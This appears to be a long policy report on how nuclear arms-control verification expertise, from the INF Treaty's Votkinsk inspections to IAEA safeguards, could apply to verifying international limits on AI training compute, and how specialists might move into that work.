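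The staffing at Votkinsk also suggests where to find people with these skills. The treaty allowed 30 resident American inspectors, and up to 23 of them came from a contractor, Hughes Technical Services. They included civil engineers, electronics technicians, linguists and data specialists. Recruiters who approach only diplomats and laboratory scientists would miss the people who installed and ran the equipment. It is also late to be recruiting them, since a technician who was 30 in 1990 is now about 66.

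### Definitions, procedures and a stranded rail car

In their September 2026 essay, Panda and McKeon give AI researchers four main pieces of advice: avoid worst-case thinking, take definitions and mechanics seriously, do the technical work before a political opportunity appears, and assemble technical advisers. They admire the engineering already under way but worry that even excellent technical work still has to become a diplomatic agreement and a durable institution, and they think the nuclear experience can help with that. This advice is the most direct application of arms control knowledge to AI by anyone in this report.

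The United States and the Soviet Union were still settling definitions and inspection procedures after they signed the INF Treaty. Five months after signing, they exchanged notes agreeing that the treaty covered missiles carrying weapons based on future technologies. At the plant in Utah, Soviet inspectors could at first examine cargo longer than 3.68 metres. The parties lowered this threshold to 3.25 metres in December 1989, in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. The memorandum set out inspection procedures more than a year and a half after the treaty had entered into force, and inspectors had worked under provisional procedures until then. The inspection protocol of the later START I treaty was 74 pages long.

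Drafting an AI agreement would take the same patience. Daley considers a rule requiring the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips. The drafters would have to specify whether further training of an existing model starts a new run, whether two runs that share results count as one, and who adds new chips to the list. If they don't, each side can honestly reach a different total.

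Drafters also need to foresee disputes over equipment. The Americans had finished installing CargoScan by January 1990 and considered it ready. In late February, Soviet officials raised objections about data storage on magnetic tape, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. When a rail car carrying a missile left the plant on 1 March, the American commander asked for a scan, and the Soviets refused because they did not accept that the machine was operational.

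Both sides agreed to leave the car in a building in the American compound, under constant American observation. On 9 March, Soviet plant officials announced that they were taking it away. The Americans photographed the car, and the Soviets opened the canister at their request. Two more cars left the same day after being inspected manually but not X-rayed. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* calls the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

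The US secretary of state protested to his Soviet counterpart. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that this was believed to be the highest-level complaint ever made about the treaty, and that the administration feared critics would use it against new arms agreements. Experts from Washington and Moscow then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that addressed the Soviet concerns without weakening the scan. By the end of the month, CargoScan was working.

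A dispute over whether a network tap is "operational" could follow the same course as the one over the rail car. The agreement should specify who certifies the tap, whether the data centre may keep running during a dispute, and what evidence both sides must preserve. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) draws on that collapse to advise states to use technical and diplomatic channels early and, where possible, in confidence, because positions harden once a dispute becomes public.

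Panda and McKeon's advice against building verification around the most frightening possibility is harder to reconcile with current AI designs. They observe that uncertainty about an adversary's capabilities can lead governments into costly choices. Cankaya's worst-case assumptions are sensible for testing a design, but making them a condition for signing an agreement could require more access than either side would grant. Cankaya's design tolerates some gaps, so the disagreement may be smaller in practice.

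### Getting equipment ready, alone and with the rival

CargoScan also supports the advice about early technical work. It was still in research and development in January 1988, a month after the treaty was signed. Portal inspections began that July, but the machine did not start operating until late March 1990. The Americans therefore inspected for more than a year and a half without the instrument they considered essential. A similar delay would matter more for AI, because several generations of models might appear in that time.

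Baker reached much the same conclusion from a wider review. He recommends developing secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and starting a limited verification system that governments could expand quickly. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspectors started with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. AI verification could start with one declared cluster and a few non-sensitive workloads.

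In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union tested their verification methods together on two nuclear explosions. Panda and McKeon's essay includes a photograph of the first, at the Nevada Test Site, with the two countries' flags flying side by side on top of the experimental tower. A joint test lets each side see how the other's equipment behaves before an agreement depends on it, and gives the specialists practice working together while less is at stake.

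In an AI counterpart, American and Chinese engineers might install the same tap on a small cluster in each country. Each team would run declared workloads and secretly falsify some, and the other team would try to find the false ones. Amodo's pilot and Lucid's test site could supply equipment and experience, but neither project is a test between rival governments. The exchange of verification experts that Panda and McKeon propose would be a cheaper first step.

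*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* argues that verification needs technical experts to make sure it is feasible, effective and acceptable, and diplomats to negotiate it. The team behind the report had a similar mix of experience. Adam Bernstein spent nearly three decades at US national laboratories, Laura Rockwood was the principal author of the IAEA's model additional protocol, and Nikolai Sokov took part in the INF and START I negotiations for Moscow. At the project's three-day workshop, 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers simulated negotiations on verifying warheads. An AI negotiating team would need a similar mix of people, and a similar exercise about a data centre would be easy to organise.

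### What the Alva Myrdal Centre found in old treaties

Individual cases can mislead because people remember the dramatic ones. Two analyses from the April 2026 research sprint of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University look for patterns across many agreements.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari use data on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They sort inspectors into three groups: those sent by the treaty parties, those employed by an organisation the treaty creates, and those borrowed from an existing organisation. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral ones.

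They also find that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at 8 to 9 times the rate that parties inspecting each other did. Their examples are the IAEA's cameras and seals and the test ban organisation's network of 337 facilities. They conclude from this that continuous monitoring of compute should come first in an AI treaty, with on-site inspections as a backstop.

The ratio is weak support for that conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not report the two rates behind the ratio, and with only 99 mechanisms in the data, a handful of cases could change it a lot. The kind of treaty may also explain the difference better than the kind of inspector does. A worldwide test ban needs sensors around the world, whoever runs them. Votkinsk shows that two rivals can keep permanent equipment at each other's sites without an international organisation.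 For a deal between the United States and China alone, that precedent may be more useful than the average for institutions.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new body for a multilateral AI treaty, modelled mainly on the international chemical weapons inspectorate. It would monitor electricity, chip exports, cloud use and data that operators volunteer, then send inspectors to investigate anomalies or make routine visits to the most important sites. Unusual compute use would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. This addresses a political weakness in older treaties, where states rarely challenged a violator with a powerful ally. It would also put great pressure on whoever set the trigger, since a false alarm could send foreign inspectors into a company's data centre.

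In the second analysis, Wan and colleagues score the verification intensity of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six variables. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access have the highest weights, at 2.0 each, followed by automatic triggers and coverage of a weapon's life cycle, at 1.5 each. The independence of inspectors and provisions on satellites and other national means of monitoring have lower weights.

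| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons score about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but risk does not explain all the differences. The Open Skies treaty, which allows observation flights, scores above the high-risk average, while the Biological Weapons Convention scores far below it. Wan and colleagues attribute these exceptions to the politics of the negotiations. The three highest scores belong to treaties between Washington and Moscow, where each side had the motive and the capacity to demand strict checks from the other.

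For AI, they expect reporting duties and agreed triggers to be more feasible than deep access to systems and training data. This is plausible, though the score can't be used to test it. The team chose the weights, and users of its online tool can change the ranking by choosing others. Politics is not among the six variables, so the explanation for the exceptions is an interpretation. The score also measures what a treaty provides for, not whether its inspectors would catch cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention gets almost 19 points even though its members never agreed on a verification protocol.

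## Which skills did not carry over, and what had to be learned?

Nuclear inspectors can measure radiation and analyse dust, but neither skill helps determine what a chip has computed. A nuclear specialist who moves into compute verification has to learn enough hardware security, cryptography, networking and machine learning to judge designs that other people build. The specialist also has to revise some habits of thought, because AI changes faster than nuclear technology, private companies build most of it, and anyone who has a model can copy it.

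Most of these gaps are inferred from the technology. None of the sources consulted contains a first-hand account of retraining by someone who made this move, and people with nuclear backgrounds who discuss AI say little about what they found hard. Krawec acknowledges that satellites cannot see chips, and Vaddi that he cannot keep up with McGuire on AI's uses in nuclear policy. Murphy wrote *Two Black Boxes* after a week in the San Francisco Bay Area, and she stresses in it that nuclear policymakers and AI developers urgently need to understand more of each other's fields. She works on nuclear policy in general, so her account does not show what a verifier in particular must learn.

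### No trace on the chip

Inspectors can get evidence from uranium and plutonium that does not depend on the operator's records. This evidence can last for years in the dust they swab. Baker notes in his 2023 study that both materials are fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Obtaining weapon-usable material is also the hardest step in making a bomb, so tracking it covers the most important step.

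A chip computes by switching electrical signals, and later jobs overwrite its memory. Inspectors using a detector would find little difference between a chip that spent a month training a banned model and one that ran weather forecasts. They might find logs or model files on a disk, but the operator can delete or forge those.

A working chip does give off some signals. Ansari reports that classifiers, which are programs trained to sort jobs by type, used power draw, network bandwidth, how busy each chip was and similar signals to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. That figure applies to cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against an operator who disguises training as something else.

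A classifier that is 95% accurate would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, 10 of which are undeclared training, and the classifier gets 5% of each kind wrong. It would flag nine or ten of the undeclared jobs and about 50 of the others, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false.

A power meter alone provides less information. BLOOM, an older language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, according to Ansari. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or 0.15% of the load of a 100-megawatt data centre. Today's largest runs use far more and would be easier to detect, but Ansari knows of no published study of how often power readings would raise false alarms. An operator can also alter a data centre's power use by giving chips pointless work, whereas shielding can hide plutonium's radiation but cannot change how plutonium decays.

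*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. That argument concerns how a model will behave. Recomputation can give a fairly objective answer to the narrower question of whether a declared computation produced a declared output, but only if someone recorded the computation when it happened. Otherwise, a verifier who arrives afterwards may have nothing reliable to examine. Much of the job therefore shifts from finding traces to making sure that trustworthy equipment creates a record and that nobody alters it.

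### What a nuclear specialist needs to know

**Hardware security** is about whether a device does only what its users believe it does. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that track how many operations they perform. Ansari considers using these counters as a meter the weakest option against a determined cheat, because engineers designed them for debugging and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. Before trusting a meter, a specialist should ask who can rewrite its firmware, who holds the key that signs its readings, and who made the chip.

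Ansari also describes two purpose-built designs. One spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, so an attacker must defeat many of them, although each is physically exposed. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would use no more than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. The other design puts a single guard processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. Ansari cites estimates that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

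Anyone who has designed seals will find part of this familiar. Ansari argues that the right standard for the hardware is to make tampering evident, as IAEA equipment does, rather than impossible.

**Cryptography** requires close attention to what a proof establishes. A false log also has a valid hash, so a matching hash does not show that the recorded data were true. A hash may also fail to hide the data. If an entry contains only the name of one of 1,000 known models, the verifier can hash all 1,000 names and see which one matches, unless the designers added a random value before hashing.

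A more advanced tool, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a prover show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Daley points out that such a proof limits what the verifier learns only under stated assumptions, and that a government must still decide how much remaining risk to accept. A former treaty official should be able to ask what statement is being proved and which assumptions could fail, but does not need to derive the mathematics.

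Specialists need to understand **networking** to know what a tap can capture. The data chips exchange while training a model together are much better evidence of their work than traffic leaving the building. A tap on the outside links might catch someone sending out a model, but it could miss an undeclared training run that stays inside. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to use data exchanged within a cluster to confirm that the cluster ran only the claimed workload.

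Specialists need **machine learning** knowledge to draw conclusions about a training run from physical readings. Chips rarely work at their full theoretical speed, and the share they achieve depends on the model and on how engineers divide the work. For example, a hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, could perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. At 35% of full speed, the total would be about 9.1 × 10²⁴, and at 40% it would be about 1.04 × 10²⁵.

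The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risks. For a training run close to that threshold, an analyst who could count the chips but not tell 35% utilization from 40% would not know whether the run had exceeded it.

A prover might also write code and data specifically to pass a partial recomputation. Baker and colleagues want tests that detect this, and designing them takes someone who understands how people train models.

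Like nuclear specialists, people who already work on hardware governance and security would have something to learn. Ansari observes that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists write almost all of the work on hardware governance without engaging with the engineering in detail, while engineers who write about hardware security rarely consider governance.

### Where nuclear experience fits RAND's six approaches

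Baker and colleagues do not assess whether nuclear experience would help with their six approaches, so the ratings below are inferred from the tasks involved. Nobody has tested them by having nuclear specialists do the work.

| Approach | Main expertise needed | Does nuclear experience help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chip design, firmware, cryptography | No | The work is on circuits and code inside the chip |
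| Network taps | Networking, electronics, cryptography, machine learning | Partly | Seals and custody records carry over, but reading the traffic does not |
| Analog sensors | Electrical measurement, signal analysis, machine learning | Partly | Calibration carries over, but linking power to a workload does not |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employment law, secure communication, protection of staff | Partly | Analysts can weigh a tip but may not know how to protect an AI engineer |
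| Interviews with staff | Questioning, knowledge of AI development | Yes | Inspectors already compare what plant staff tell them with records |
| National intelligence | Collection and analysis, knowledge of the AI industry | Yes | Arms control monitors already combine sources about a rival |

Among the technical approaches, analog sensors look like the best starting point for a laboratory scientist. Someone who has calibrated radiation detectors will ask about the error on a reading before relying on it. Lucid aims to estimate compute to within 10%, but at a site with 100,000 chips, a 10% error equals the work of 10,000 chips, enough that it could hide a violation on the scale that the RAND working paper covers.

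Even for skills marked "yes" in the table, a nuclear specialist would need to work with a machine learning engineer, because an interviewer who knows nothing about training runs will miss false answers that the engineer would notice at once. Nuclear practice does supply a rule for refusals, though. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement could also make the refusal itself a breach.

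Nuclear experience appears to help most with the verification approaches that rely on people. Baker and colleagues list no research challenges for these approaches in their summary table, partly because their research was unclassified. An employer recruiting from that table alone would look for engineers and might overlook interviewers and intelligence analysts.

Baker and colleagues class the satellite images and open-source information that Krawec works with as less robust supplements to the six approaches. The safeguards skill with the best record on real data centres therefore has only a supporting role in their plan.

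### Habits of thought that need revising

Panda, one of the movers, provides some direct evidence in a *Foreign Affairs* article written with Christopher LaRoche, a fellow in the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy programme. Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News September 22, 2026* (2026) lists the article as "The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy", and Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs* is a Russian translation of it. Panda and LaRoche explain how the two fields differ, but not what either of them personally had to learn.

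#### Stable technology and fast-changing AI

Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, so a treaty's technical definitions could stay useful for years. The compute used to train the most advanced AI models grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, according to Ansari. A fixed limit can soon cover far too many models or the wrong ones.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Daley notes that more efficient training may let a developer stay under a limit and still produce the kind of model the limit was meant to catch. If efficiency doubled every year, then in three years a run one-eighth the size of today's would produce an equally capable model. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute longer when it answers, with no new training run to declare. A drafter with a nuclear background would have to plan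 for frequent changes to the limit, and sometimes to what it measures.

Inspection schedules also need to be rethought. Nuclear specialists use "breakout time" to mean the time between deciding to build a weapon and having one. Brundage writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that the 2015 Iran nuclear deal aimed to keep it at around a year. He thinks some specific but important changes in AI could take hours, minutes or even seconds, although the most dangerous activities might take months. Daley argues that monitoring has to work during training, because finding a violation after someone has trained and copied a model provides information but no warning.

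#### State facilities and private firms

LaRoche and Panda write, in Minval Politika's translation, that states developed nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, whereas private companies with strong commercial motives build most AI. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) add in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments and international organisations can design rules.

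Daley expects AI companies, cloud providers, chip makers, export officials and intelligence agencies, each with different secrets and incentives, to carry out much of an agreement. A verifier therefore needs to understand cloud contracts, trade secrets and customers' rights as well as diplomacy. Some of this is familiar from nuclear work, and Baker includes restrictions on corporate as well as government activity among the likely similarities between the two fields. A safeguards inspector who has worked with plant operators probably has less to learn about dealing with companies than someone who has visited only missile bases.

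#### Nuclear material and copyable weights

Material balance accounting works because stolen plutonium is missing from the inventory. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, leaves the original untouched, so the inventory still balances. Dnes.bg's *Късметът може да изчезне*, a Bulgarian account of LaRoche and Panda's article, cites the ease of copying, transferring and adapting models as a major difference from bomb material.

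An inspector used to watching doors and vehicles would have to learn to look for small leaks in authorised network traffic, because a thief does not need a fast connection to steal a model. Copying a hypothetical one-terabyte model over a hidden link would take about 93 days at one megabit a second, or about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second.

Verification can do much less once a model has been stolen or openly released. Very little can then stop the model from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), according to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Destroying one copy does not show that the others are gone. Accounting skills remain useful for the chips, but protecting a model is a problem of information security.

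### Why better monitoring can lead to demands for more

Arms control specialists already know that inspections can expose secrets. Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that in AI this problem can reinforce itself, so that a technical improvement makes agreement harder. His example is a US-Chinese rule on declaring large training runs, and he assumes that each government wants early warning of what the other is doing.

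Daley starts with the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one government about another's compliance may also expose weaknesses the first could exploit in a war. The difficulty depends partly on the technology. Missile silos are distinctive, fixed and fairly easy to observe from a distance. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the surrounding plant may contain unrelated commercial secrets.

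AI clusters are somewhere between these cases. They are large industrial installations, but the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. A monitor checking whether a run stayed below the limit might also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

Better analysis increases the risk of exposing a host's sensitive information, even if the monitor collects nothing new. A series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outage records might reveal how reliable a country's computing infrastructure is. The host must also consider what more capable AI could one day infer from data the monitor has kept. If the host restricts access for that reason, the monitor becomes less certain that the host is complying.

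Politicians then have to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, gives the example of muffling a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban could emphasise the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters could emphasise how difficult cheating would be.

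Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise point to the uncertainty that restricted access creates and demand stricter monitoring. That would expose more secrets and lead the host to resist again.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it could reveal, and the host should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. An information barrier does this for one measurement, and Daley wants the same for an entire system, including repeated questions and combinations of data. He cites an experiment that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but admits that nobody knows whether the idea would work against a state.

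He also wants a jointly trusted panel to test claims about possible cheating under conditions agreed in advance. The panel would keep sensitive methods secret and publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. This might make it harder for opponents to raise a new technical objection each time agreement seemed close.

Daley describes a plausible mechanism, but he has no example of AI negotiations that followed it. The dispute over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk ended in a compromise instead. AI may prove harder because better computers might extract a great deal from years of data centre records, whereas they will not extract much more from a measurement of a missile's length. A treaty veteran will recognise the fear of spying and the politics of doubt, but estimating what future AI could infer from stored data requires different expertise.

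### Could AI verification become as manageable as nuclear verification?

In 2023, Baker argued that compliance with AI rules could be verified for one type of AI activity, with enough preparation. For each main obstacle to verification, he looked for a nuclear case in which states accepted something similar or harder. For example, governments may be reluctant to disclose where their data centres are, but nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and Washington and Moscow even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. He made similar comparisons for the cost of inspections and the lack of legal precedents.

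Baker considered only training on large numbers of specialised chips, verified through mechanisms built onto those chips. His conclusion holds only if engineers and governments first make the demanding preparations he recommends. He also conceded that states will probably accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons as long as they treat AI security as a low priority.

Baker bases his confidence partly on the nuclear record. He found no known major failures in the strongest widely used systems for non-proliferation, US-Russian arms limits and test bans, and those systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker earlier systems failed, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. The record is encouraging, but it includes few attempts at cheating and would omit any violation that nobody discovered.

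LaRoche and Panda think the nuclear comparison gives too favourable a picture. In Minval Politika's translation, they argue that pressure from the superpowers or the cost of a weapons programme often restrained states more than international institutions did. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early programmes under American pressure. Israeli air strikes destroyed programmes in Iraq and Syria, and Sweden and Switzerland stopped partly because of the expense. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built weapons anyway. LaRoche and Panda add that nuclear material is much easier to trace and account for than the components of AI.

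Baker's study predates that article by three years but offers a partial reply. He notes that the four countries that acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty either never joined it or left it. Their weapons show that the treaty's reach is limited more than they show that its inspectors cannot detect cheating. LaRoche and Panda could fairly answer that detection has limited value if the most determined states stay outside an agreement or ignore what inspectors find. Baker deliberately sets aside most of those political questions, so his argument and theirs are partly compatible.

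Brundage disputes the point about tracing, at least for hardware. He considers chip supply chains much easier to monitor than nuclear ones because there is only one TSMC and one ASML, the company whose machines print the most advanced chips, while nine countries have nuclear weapons. This compares suppliers with weapon owners, so it does not prove his claim, but the concentration of chip production is an advantage for monitoring.

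Brundage thinks tracking the ten largest data centres may be feasible, but tracking the largest 1,000 would be much harder, as would finding out whether a company had disabled an important safety feature. Writing during the bombing of Iran, he observed that hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main findings there, but the agency's access and credibility had not prevented the conflict.

Other critics reject the comparison more broadly. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and too different from nuclear technology for the comparison to be a basis for policy. An analysis from NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, calls applying "count-and-cap" verification to AI a category error, because the real competition is over compute, chip factories, talent and energy.

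This objection applies more to treating AI as a stockpile of weapons than to checking compute, since an inspector can count chips. But a government that believes it is in an industrial race may refuse to limit its chips. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 has no verification or enforcement mechanisms (*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, War on the Rocks, 2026).

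The Biological Weapons Convention may be a better warning for AI verification than the nuclear treaties. Fujimoto and Benz attribute its lack of a verification system to the mix of governments and private companies involved, the worldwide spread of research capabilities, and the many legitimate uses of biology. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify, but still propose research into whether limits on compute could reduce its risks. Their position shows that someone can accept the main differences critics point out without giving up on verification.

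*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Hatz replies to critics that many uses of the analogy do not depend on close similarity, such as supplying concepts, widening the range of policies people consider, and showing which nuclear methods are likely to fail in AI. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that any particular verification method will work on a data centre.

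Panda still finds some nuclear lessons useful and recommends several in his essay with McKeon. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast episode published on 9 October, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. If governments took that advice, national regulators might need people with verification skills before any treaty body did.

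## How do people make the move, and what stands in the way?

Christina Krawec is the only person known to have moved from nuclear verification into sustained work on AI verification, and she did so through a series of temporary fellowships. Other specialists have written an essay, joined a working group or attended a meeting while keeping their nuclear jobs. These less demanding routes are open to many more people, but none is yet known to have led to a salaried post in compute verification.

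### Fellowships and courses

A research fellowship such as ERA's gives a specialist money, mentors and time to answer one question. Krawec wrote her paper on IAEA tools and her satellite study through her fellowships, and she kept her consultancy, Earthnote.

Krawec also suggests projects for other analysts, such as building her proposed database, testing how well optical, radar and thermal images reveal what a data centre is doing, and looking for an AI counterpart to the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Programme. That programme gives member states nuclear technology, material and training as long as they meet their safeguards obligations.

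Fellowship places can be hard to get. The Federation of American Scientists chose its 2026 AI safety fellows from 3,700 applicants (*From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, 2026). The programme covers AI policy in general, and probably few of the applicants had nuclear experience. But even if it had offered 37 places, it would have turned away 99% of applicants.

The Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator teaches AI to mid-career professionals in national security. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort*, participants get technical training in the San Francisco Bay Area and join policy labs, with support from Carnegie Corporation of New York. Some of the first cohort research AI and satellite sensing for monitoring nuclear weapons, which is close to verification. But the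 institute presents them as people who need to understand AI for their current work, so it apparently expects them to stay in the nuclear field. The Bay Area visit that Murphy joined lasted a week, which is enough time to learn what a network tap does but hardly enough to judge its design.

### Consulting, writing and advising

A consultant can take on AI work gradually while keeping nuclear clients. Earthnote serves both US laboratories and technology firms, though the Federation of American Scientists does not say whether any client has paid for work on AI verification. Fellowships funded both of Krawec's main publications on the subject, so consulting may have done more to support her move than to cause it.

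Writing with AI researchers requires even less of a commitment. Yanliang Pan, of a nonproliferation centre, co-wrote the Oxford report on verification with 26 others, and no source consulted here shows that this led to a new post. Negotiators have also contributed through interviews, without having to change jobs. In the podcast episode *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Shapira says the founders of Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI risk, based a recent analysis on interviews with leading arms control negotiators. The analysis concludes that a US-Chinese AI treaty will not happen on present trends.

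A specialist can also comment on a technical draft. Cankaya asks for such help and also wants to hear from people who have "adjacent skills and learn fast". Commenting on drafts takes the least effort of the routes, but it is the hardest to trace because acknowledgements rarely mention a reader's earlier career.

Working groups bring the two fields together for longer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs and Working Group Experts* lists James McKeon and David Abecassis of MIRI in the same group, which discusses competition in AI. The initiative's senior members include MIRI's chief executive, GovAI's Rebecca Hersman and retired generals. The other senior members make it more likely that Hersman is the former head of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. But the initiative is about AI in the command and control of nuclear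 weapons, so its members are not designing checks on data centres.

Conferences reach more people. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026) reports that over 100 experts met in California on 8–9 April. They included staff from AI companies and the US national laboratories, which would need to cooperate on monitoring equipment. The subject was again AI in the nuclear and biological fields.

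### The April 2026 research sprint

That same month, the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University ran a two-day online event for people who wanted to try research on arms control and AI. The centre's *Research Sprint* (2026) invited researchers, students and practitioners to form teams of two to four, or to apply alone and let the centre match them. Each team chose a question from a prepared list, had facilitators available, and presented its findings at the end of the second day. Teams could produce a blog post, a policy brief or a data visualisation.

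The roughly 60 participants formed more than 20 teams, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*. The centre's *Programme* (2026) does not say how many were arms control professionals rather than early-career researchers or students. It names eight who presented their work at the centre's conference in June: five master's students, two independent researchers, and a marketing and research executive. None is listed with a post at an inspectorate or a weapons laboratory. The eight may not be typical of the 60, since four of the students were at Uppsala, where the conference took place.

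Besides the two treaty analyses by Andersson Sundén, Wan and their colleagues, one team asked whether strict verification deters states from joining an agreement, and another devised a four-level "ladder" of how intrusive verification can be. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues recommend that governments start by overseeing AI laboratories through bilateral arrangements. All four authors are alumni of a youth disarmament forum. Schwab's *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms* examines what sets off an inspection. An essay from the sprint, published by the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), urges states to form a coalition on military AI without waiting for consensus. Most of this is treaty research. The AI inspectorate that Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed came closest to compute verification.

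No source consulted covers the participants after June, so it is unknown whether the sprint led any of them into AI work. Ammara Durrani, one of the presenters, was an independent AI governance researcher by then, but the programme gives no start date for that work.

The sprint gave participants a link to influential people in the AI field. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *International AI Governance* lists Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind and Robert Trager of the Oxford initiative as advisers to the working group that organised it. In two days online, a nuclear specialist can find out whether the subject interests them. A published output could also support a fellowship application, though the sprint can't replace months of technical work.

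### Panda and McKeon's proposed exchange

In their September essay, Panda and McKeon propose an "expert verification exchange" to bring nuclear and AI specialists together. In a note above the essay, Panda writes that "the two communities need to talk more".

An exchange could teach both sides, whereas the accelerator mainly teaches nuclear specialists about AI. A treaty inspector could learn what a network tap records, and the engineer who built the tap could learn why a host government might refuse to install it. They could also work out whether a given AI proposal should borrow from safeguards or from arms control.

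The exchange had apparently not begun by early October 2026, two weeks after the essay was published. Searches found no announcement of a first meeting. McKeon's new project may or may not be the exchange.

### Money, location and the lack of inspection work

Short-term funding is the best-documented obstacle. Krawec's fellowships were temporary, and Cankaya reports that the field is short of money. Someone who left a steady job at a laboratory would have few comparable jobs to go to.

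Nuclear funders offer some money for independent work, but it is limited too. According to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025), four philanthropic organisations planned to distribute that sum over two years, probably in grants of at least $500,000, which would allow no more than 20 grants. Individual experts could apply, but they would compete with think tanks and universities, which are better equipped to manage grants of that size. The fund is for research on nuclear threats, including how new technologies complicate them, so a proposal to test network taps might not qualify.

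Krawec proposes an international research initiative on AI verification, perhaps within the Global Partnership on AI, which belongs to the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The initiative's researchers could develop ways to measure compute and write formal standards, which do not yet exist. It could offer longer contracts than a fellowship, but Krawec gives no budget or staffing plan.

Location is a problem for anyone settled near an IAEA office or a national laboratory. MIRI's research post is in Berkeley, ERA is in Cambridge and Amodo is in Sheffield, so a safeguards analyst in Vienna would have to move for any post that required attendance. The Uppsala sprint was held online, and three of the eight presenters joined the June conference remotely. Cankaya wants programme managers for a "distributed research effort", so there may be more remote work in future.

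Laboratory staff may have to keep their public comments on AI separate from their jobs. When Pranay Vaddi discussed nuclear weapons and AI on ChinaTalk, he said he was speaking in a personal capacity and not for Sandia, the Department of Energy or the US government. The constraint is mild, since he still took part, but an employee speaking privately can't give a project the laboratory's endorsement.

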